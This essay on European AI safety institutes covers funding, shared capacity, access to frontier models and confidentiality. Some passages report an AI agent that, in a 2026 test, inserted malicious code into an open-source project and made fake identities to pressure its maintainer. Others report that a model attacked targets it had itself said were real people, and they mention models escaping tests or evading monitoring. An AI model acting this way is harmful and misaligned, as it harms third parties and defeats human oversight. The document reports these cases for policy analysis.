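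Finance ministries often want their country's researchers to get about as much out of a common fund as the country pays in. A virtual common pot guarantees this by spending each country's money only on its own researchers. The UK's terms for joining Horizon Europe also provide for compensation if British researchers win much less than Britain contributes.

The most important example is the European Space Agency, which in 2010 received about two-thirds of the money European governments put into coordinated research (€2.7 billion of €4.2 billion). The agency tries to give each member's industry contracts roughly in proportion to that member's contributions. Governments have therefore been most willing to pool research money where they could expect much of it back. The promise of contracts is not the only explanation, because space projects are also too expensive for most countries to attempt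 alone.

Fair returns do little damage to total research output if each country has good projects to fund. They do more harm when the partners need one excellent result. If the four countries in the example pooled all their effort in a single team, it could put 95 units into a test method, whereas the largest team would have only 60 if each country got its own contribution back. A small country could spend its 5 units on work that no one would choose over the leader's.

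A government could count useful results as part of its return. A country that pays €2 million towards a test abroad might get an early warning that saves its hospitals far more. But the finance minister can see the €2 million leave the country, while nobody can be sure what the warning would be worth. The same politics exists inside Germany, where several regions campaigned to host the new institute and Saarland offered to cover its rent for a time. Reserving some posts or training places for every contributing country might satisfy ministers at a lower cost than splitting up the research.

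### Remedies for weak capacity

#### EU money

EU money can fill gaps in a joint call, as in the earlier funding example, but governments may come to depend on it. During the financial crisis, some countries relied heavily on the EU's structural funds for poorer regions. Doussineau and colleagues thought this probably contributed to short-term stability but not necessarily to lasting capacity.

In Slovakia, national support for competitive research funding fell from 35.1 per cent in 2008 to 16.8 per cent in 2011, while EU money became more important from 2010. The government may have let EU money replace its own, although the economic crisis would have strained its budget anyway. In several countries, the strict requirements attached to EU funding encouraged governments to award more of their own money competitively and evaluate it better. For AI safety, the EU could require governments to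 maintain their own spending and gradually take over salaries that the EU initially pays.

#### Specialisation by country

Small countries do not need to cover every risk. One could test models in its own language, for example, while another studied attacks on electricity networks. Some of INESIA's eleven projects for 2026 and 2027 are already specialised, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*. Its members are building an open-source reference library to help evaluate tools that detect AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and developing methods to test the security of products that use AI. Other countries could use the results without a team of their own.

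The UK plans to spend £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Few European countries could match that, and it would make little sense for them to try. But specialisation works only if the specialist country keeps its programme running and shares the results. If Britain closed the laboratory after a change of government, its partners could not quickly replace it.

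INESIA also plans to study systemic risks and AI agents itself, so it is not relying on others for the main risks. It is too early to judge the results because the projects run until the end of 2027.

#### Seconded staff

An institute can learn a lot by lending someone to a stronger partner for a year. But a team of five loses a fifth of its staff in the meantime, and the host may offer the visitor a permanent job. A richer partner could send one of its own experts to the smaller institute instead, or pay for a temporary replacement.

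European research funders have often borrowed expertise for shorter periods. Cyprus used Greek researchers to review its grant applications, and Romania's rules set a 50 per cent share of foreign experts, with some exceptions. Such arrangements can make up for a shortage of independent reviewers at home, but they do not give a country people who can run a difficult test when a new model comes out. That would need longer exchanges, and there is no good evidence yet on how well those work for AI safety.

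#### Shared computing

Sharing computers has the most encouraging precedent, which is the sharing of large research facilities. European countries contributed very unequally to planning these facilities, closely in line with their research budgets. Even so, Doussineau and colleagues found that researchers from EU countries generally had access without serious problems. Helping to build a facility made access easier. Researchers from outside the EU depended on agreements with each institution, which could matter for British teams.

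The EU paid only for the early phases of those research facilities, so the countries involved had to cover the running costs. Access to a supercomputer is also less useful if nobody on the team can run a long agent test on it, so a shared computing scheme for AI safety would need engineers to help visiting teams. It would also need reserved time for urgent tests, because a small institute might otherwise have to wait months while larger research groups used the machines.

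### What a strong leader can do for weak partners

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can answer that Europe is better off with one excellent institute than with four mediocre ones. The British institute has used some of its money to help others. It gives away Inspect, and the Alignment Project offers outside researchers computing resources as well as grants, as the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reported. None of this would have happened so soon if cooperation had required all the institutes to have equal budgets first.

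This answer is convincing for tools and methods that the leader can publish, and fairly convincing for research, as long as the leader pays for foreign teams or the weaker countries have some money of their own. But the leader's help is voluntary too, so Britain can change its priorities without asking the countries that use its tools. Those countries must also pay specialists to run the tools, even when the tools are free. A small institute needs at least a few permanent staff to notice when the leader's test does not fit its own country.

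The British institute would have a more selfish reason to pay for a partner's secure computers, because a leak there could expose British findings. In the four-country example, the leader can raise the smallest effort from 0 to 5 by giving up 5 of its 60 units. The leader could also protect its secrets without spending anything, by sharing them only with institutes that are already secure.

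## What national security and access to models keep from being shared

An institute may not be free to share a finding even with a secure partner. The company that supplied the model may have limited what the institute can tell others. The finding may also expose a weakness in the defences of the institute's country, which the government might keep from close allies.

### Four kinds of findings

Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased model on a copy of a real electricity network's control system, and the model breaks into it in four of ten attempts. The test would produce four kinds of findings.

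| Kind of finding | In the example | What limits sharing | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | How to build the simulated network and score an attack | Very little, once the institute removes dangerous details | Anyone |
| Aggregate finding | Some current models can break into such systems | Readers may guess which model it was | Usually anyone |
| Result on a named model | This model succeeded on four of ten attempts | The agreement with the developer; for a regulator, a legal duty of confidentiality | Whoever the agreement or the law allows |
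| Classified finding | The weakness the model used, and which power stations have it | Official secrecy | People with security clearance in governments that can protect it |

Institutes own their test methods and can publish them, along with their mistakes. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a British cyber test in July 2026 in which an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the person in charge to approve it. The British institute had given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. Because the institute disclosed this, others could tighten their own tests.

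Aggregate findings can be useful without revealing any one company's results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government can use that estimate to plan its defences without knowing how each closed model scored.

Results on named models are sometimes public too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how Anthropic's model behaved in the July incident. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, so the findings matter to any institute that tests agents in simulations.

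How much an institute can publish about a named model depends on its agreement with the developer. Governments rarely publish these agreements in full, but Krone's *Anthropic gewährt externen Prüfern Zutritt* describes Anthropic's terms for private assessors. On the lowest of three levels, assessors carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. On the middle level, they learn more and can publish without permission. Anthropic can ask them for cuts, but they may dispute these requests in public. On the highest level, six staff members of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, get access to Anthropic's internal systems, but not to customer data or the model's architecture.

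A regulator that obtains information by law has less freedom to share it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive in enforcing it. The government that produces a classified finding normally decides who may see it, and a partner that receives the finding may not pass it on without that government's consent.

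### Developers' control over testing

Institutes need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, and most of these developers are American. France has Mistral, but its technology lags behind its American and Chinese competitors', according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026).

The British institute relies on voluntary agreements with the main developers. It cannot make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit a model for another test. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a company too strongly could lose future access to its models. A company can mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded.

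Open models are a partial substitute for access to closed ones. If the British estimate holds, a country without that access could test open models about half a year later and learn roughly what the closed ones can do in cyberattacks. That would help it plan, but it would be too late for a warning before release. The open models may also have different faults from the closed ones.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

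Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. About 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, received it through a programme called Project Glasswing. The British institute was among the first testers outside the United States, while the EU's institutions had no access. Two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that CISA, the main American cyber defence agency, had no access either, although other US agencies were using the model. Nationality therefore does not fully explain who received early access from Anthropic.

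The Next Web reported that the Commission and Anthropic held four or five meetings, but that progress stalled and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own.

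In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides then had to agree on how to secure that access on the European side. They also had to settle what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model, according to diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. This is a reasonable concern because, for example, Anthropic might learn about flaws in EU software if ENISA searched for them with a model that ran on the company's servers.

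The US government then complicated the talks. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Access for foreign institutions remained uncertain after that. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency did have OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

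The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. British officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

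Later in September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy may delay foreign tests without always preventing them.

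Washington reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He added that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

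| Body | Known access in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Original Mythos, Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon; not Mythos 5.1 in September | Voluntary agreements |
| ENISA | GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5; not Mythos 5.1 in September | Agreements with developers |
| AI Office | Written requests for information; no announced evaluation of a closed model under its legal powers | AI Act |
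| INESIA | No known agreement on testing before release | Unknown |
| AISI Deutschland | No known agreement on testing before release | Undecided |

The French and German institutes may have private arrangements to see models before launch. INESIA, the French institute, took part in the network's joint tests. One of these included a model whose developer had not released the weights, but that is different from seeing a model before launch. The German institute has had little time to negotiate such access.

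### Whether regulators should host the German institute

Pralle and colleagues expect a further problem for the German institute because both of its host authorities also enforce rules. The Bundesnetzagentur is central to enforcing the AI Act in Germany, and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security.

Suppose a developer voluntarily tells the institute that its model sometimes evades monitoring. If the Bundesnetzagentur hears of this, it can ask the Commission to use the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, where this is necessary and proportionate for the Bundesnetzagentur's own supervision. The Commission could then demand documents and eventually impose a fine. The developer's lawyers might therefore advise it not to tell the institute anything.

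To avoid this, Pralle and colleagues recommend clearly separating the institute from regulatory powers. This may mean that the institute gives the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur only general findings that name no developer. In the electricity example, it could tell the BSI that some models can break into such control systems, but not which ones.

Such a rule might reassure developers, but it would make the findings harder to act on. The BSI could not ask the right company to fix its model, and a power company would not know whether its engineers were using that model. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action and when the institute must involve the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office. An exception for serious danger would make sense, but developers would want to know beforehand what counts as serious.

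#### The scope of the mandate

Germans also disagree about what the institute should study. Bitkom wants to limit its research to threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. According to Wählisch, researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, want it to also cover privacy, ethics and AI in areas such as employment and healthcare.

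Pralle and colleagues warn that this uncertainty could itself lead a developer to refuse the institute access, because the developer needs to know whether its scientific partner may later become a regulator. However, they want the institute to study specialised models, such as genome models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, as well as the general-purpose models that the AI Act treats as systemic risks.

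#### A company owned by the government

Pralle and colleagues favour a GmbH, a limited company owned by the federal government, as the institute's permanent form. Their model is the innovation agency SPRIND, which has freer pay rules. SPRIND can also carry 30 per cent of its yearly federal money into later years and move it between approved purposes. This would suit an institute whose priorities can change within months, but parliament would have to grant these freedoms by law.

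Pralle and colleagues argue for a company mainly on the grounds of pay and budgets. A company might also help with access, because developers could sign agreements with a body legally separate from the regulators. But the government, as sole shareholder, could instruct the company and demand information from it, so developers would probably still want written limits on what ministries may pass to the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur.

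### The case for relying on legal powers

Developers' goodwill is least reliable when a test might embarrass them, which may be when governments most need the results. This is the main argument for relying on the AI Office instead, because Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that refuses it access for an evaluation.

The AI Office began using its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relayed a Euronews report, the Commission had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts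 of their agents' break-ins insufficient.

It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding, but adds that a company need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems. The Commission can still fine the company if it gives a misleading answer. Mondaq does not explain whether the same applies to requests about general-purpose models.

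Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies in these cases. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. The Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty at that point.

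#### What the events since August suggest

The Mythos dispute gives Pralle and colleagues some support. The British institute, which has no enforcement powers, received the original model months before ENISA received Mythos 5. But Britain also had close security ties with the United States and three years of experience, so the institute's access may have had little to do with its distance from regulation. Despite that distance, the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1.

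ENISA got access less than six weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, but Anthropic had made its offer in May, so the timing is weak evidence that the powers helped. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which may have made it an easier partner than the AI Office. The Commission was still seeking companies' cooperation despite its legal powers. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about plans for its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

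The Commission has a much weaker claim to access a model that its developer keeps off the EU market. If the US government also banned the model's export, the developer could not give the Commission access without breaking American law. Legal powers are therefore most useful for models that Europeans already use, while tests before release depend mainly on goodwill. Europe has reason to want access by both routes, but separating the institute from the regulators, as Pralle and colleagues recommend, would limit what the institute could tell them.

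### National security and dependence on partners

As Pralle and colleagues argue, national security is a good reason for Germany to have its own institute. If Germany tested a model on an accurate copy of its electricity network, anyone who saw the full results would learn where the network was weak. Germans had already debated a similar worry, whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against their financial system, and that debate drew attention to the plan for an institute.

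But the institute also needs access to the model, which is likely to come from abroad. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that Germany must rely on foreign partners until it has built up its own capacity, but those partners may not be free to share much. If a developer gives its model to the British institute under a confidentiality agreement, the British may be unable to send the results to Berlin without the developer's consent, even if Germany increases its budget.

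Developers' ties to their home governments complicate such tests. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* mentions reports that Anthropic sends engineers to help the US government use its models, including for offensive operations. A European government may hesitate to run a foreign model on a copy of its electricity network if the developer can see the test. The government could ask to run the model on its own computers, but developers closely guard the weights of their best models.

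### The United Kingdom's position outside the EU

British teams can join most Horizon Europe projects, but the EU can exclude them from some calls. Article 22(5) of the Horizon Europe regulation lets the EU limit a call to organisations in member states, or in member states and other countries it chooses, when the work relates to the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The EU has used this rule for some calls on quantum technology and space.

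A call on the interpretability of open models would probably include British teams, while one on attacks against European electricity networks might not. In exceptional cases, the EU can also exclude organisations in Europe controlled by a country outside the programme or by a company based there. This could affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

Research that uses or produces classified information outside the EU also requires a security agreement with the country concerned, in which each side promises to protect the other's classified information. The EU and the UK concluded one alongside their trade agreement in December 2020. It sets rules for information that either side chooses to share but does not oblige them to share any. British participation in classified AI research therefore depends less on a further treaty than on trust and the terms of each call.

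The British institute is not a regulator, which reassures companies but could complicate exchanges with the EU's supervisor, the AI Office. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have suitable confidentiality arrangements. To send the institute a developer's documents, the Commission might need another legal basis.

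### Sharing with and without a security agreement

Non-binding coordination can cover much of safety research. Researchers on alignment, robustness and interpretability can often use open models and usually want to publish their results. In these areas, governments can agree on common priorities, run joint funding calls and share test software without exchanging secrets. They can also share aggregate findings, as long as nobody can easily work out which company the findings concern.

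A security agreement between two governments does not free their institutes to share results about named models, because the developer can still hold each institute to its contract. European institutes could jointly ask developers to accept a common clause letting an institute pass its results to named partners that promised the same confidentiality. A developer might find it harder to refuse several governments than one. But it might also tell an institute less if it knew the results would reach others, especially a partner inside a regulator.

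Project Glasswing suggests that developers can relax their terms. Anthropic let participants share findings with outside security teams, regulators and the media, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. But most of the findings concerned flaws in other organisations' software, so Anthropic had less reason to keep them private than it would have had with faults in Mythos itself.

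Governments need a security agreement, cleared staff and secure systems to exchange classified findings in full. Without these, officials can sometimes remove the secret details and send a shorter warning. In the electricity example, Britain could advise France to disconnect a certain type of control system from the internet without explaining how the model broke in or which British power stations have the same weakness. The institutes could voluntarily agree on a format for such warnings and on whom to call at night. Britain could still choose not to send a warning, and France could not check whether Britain had left out something important.
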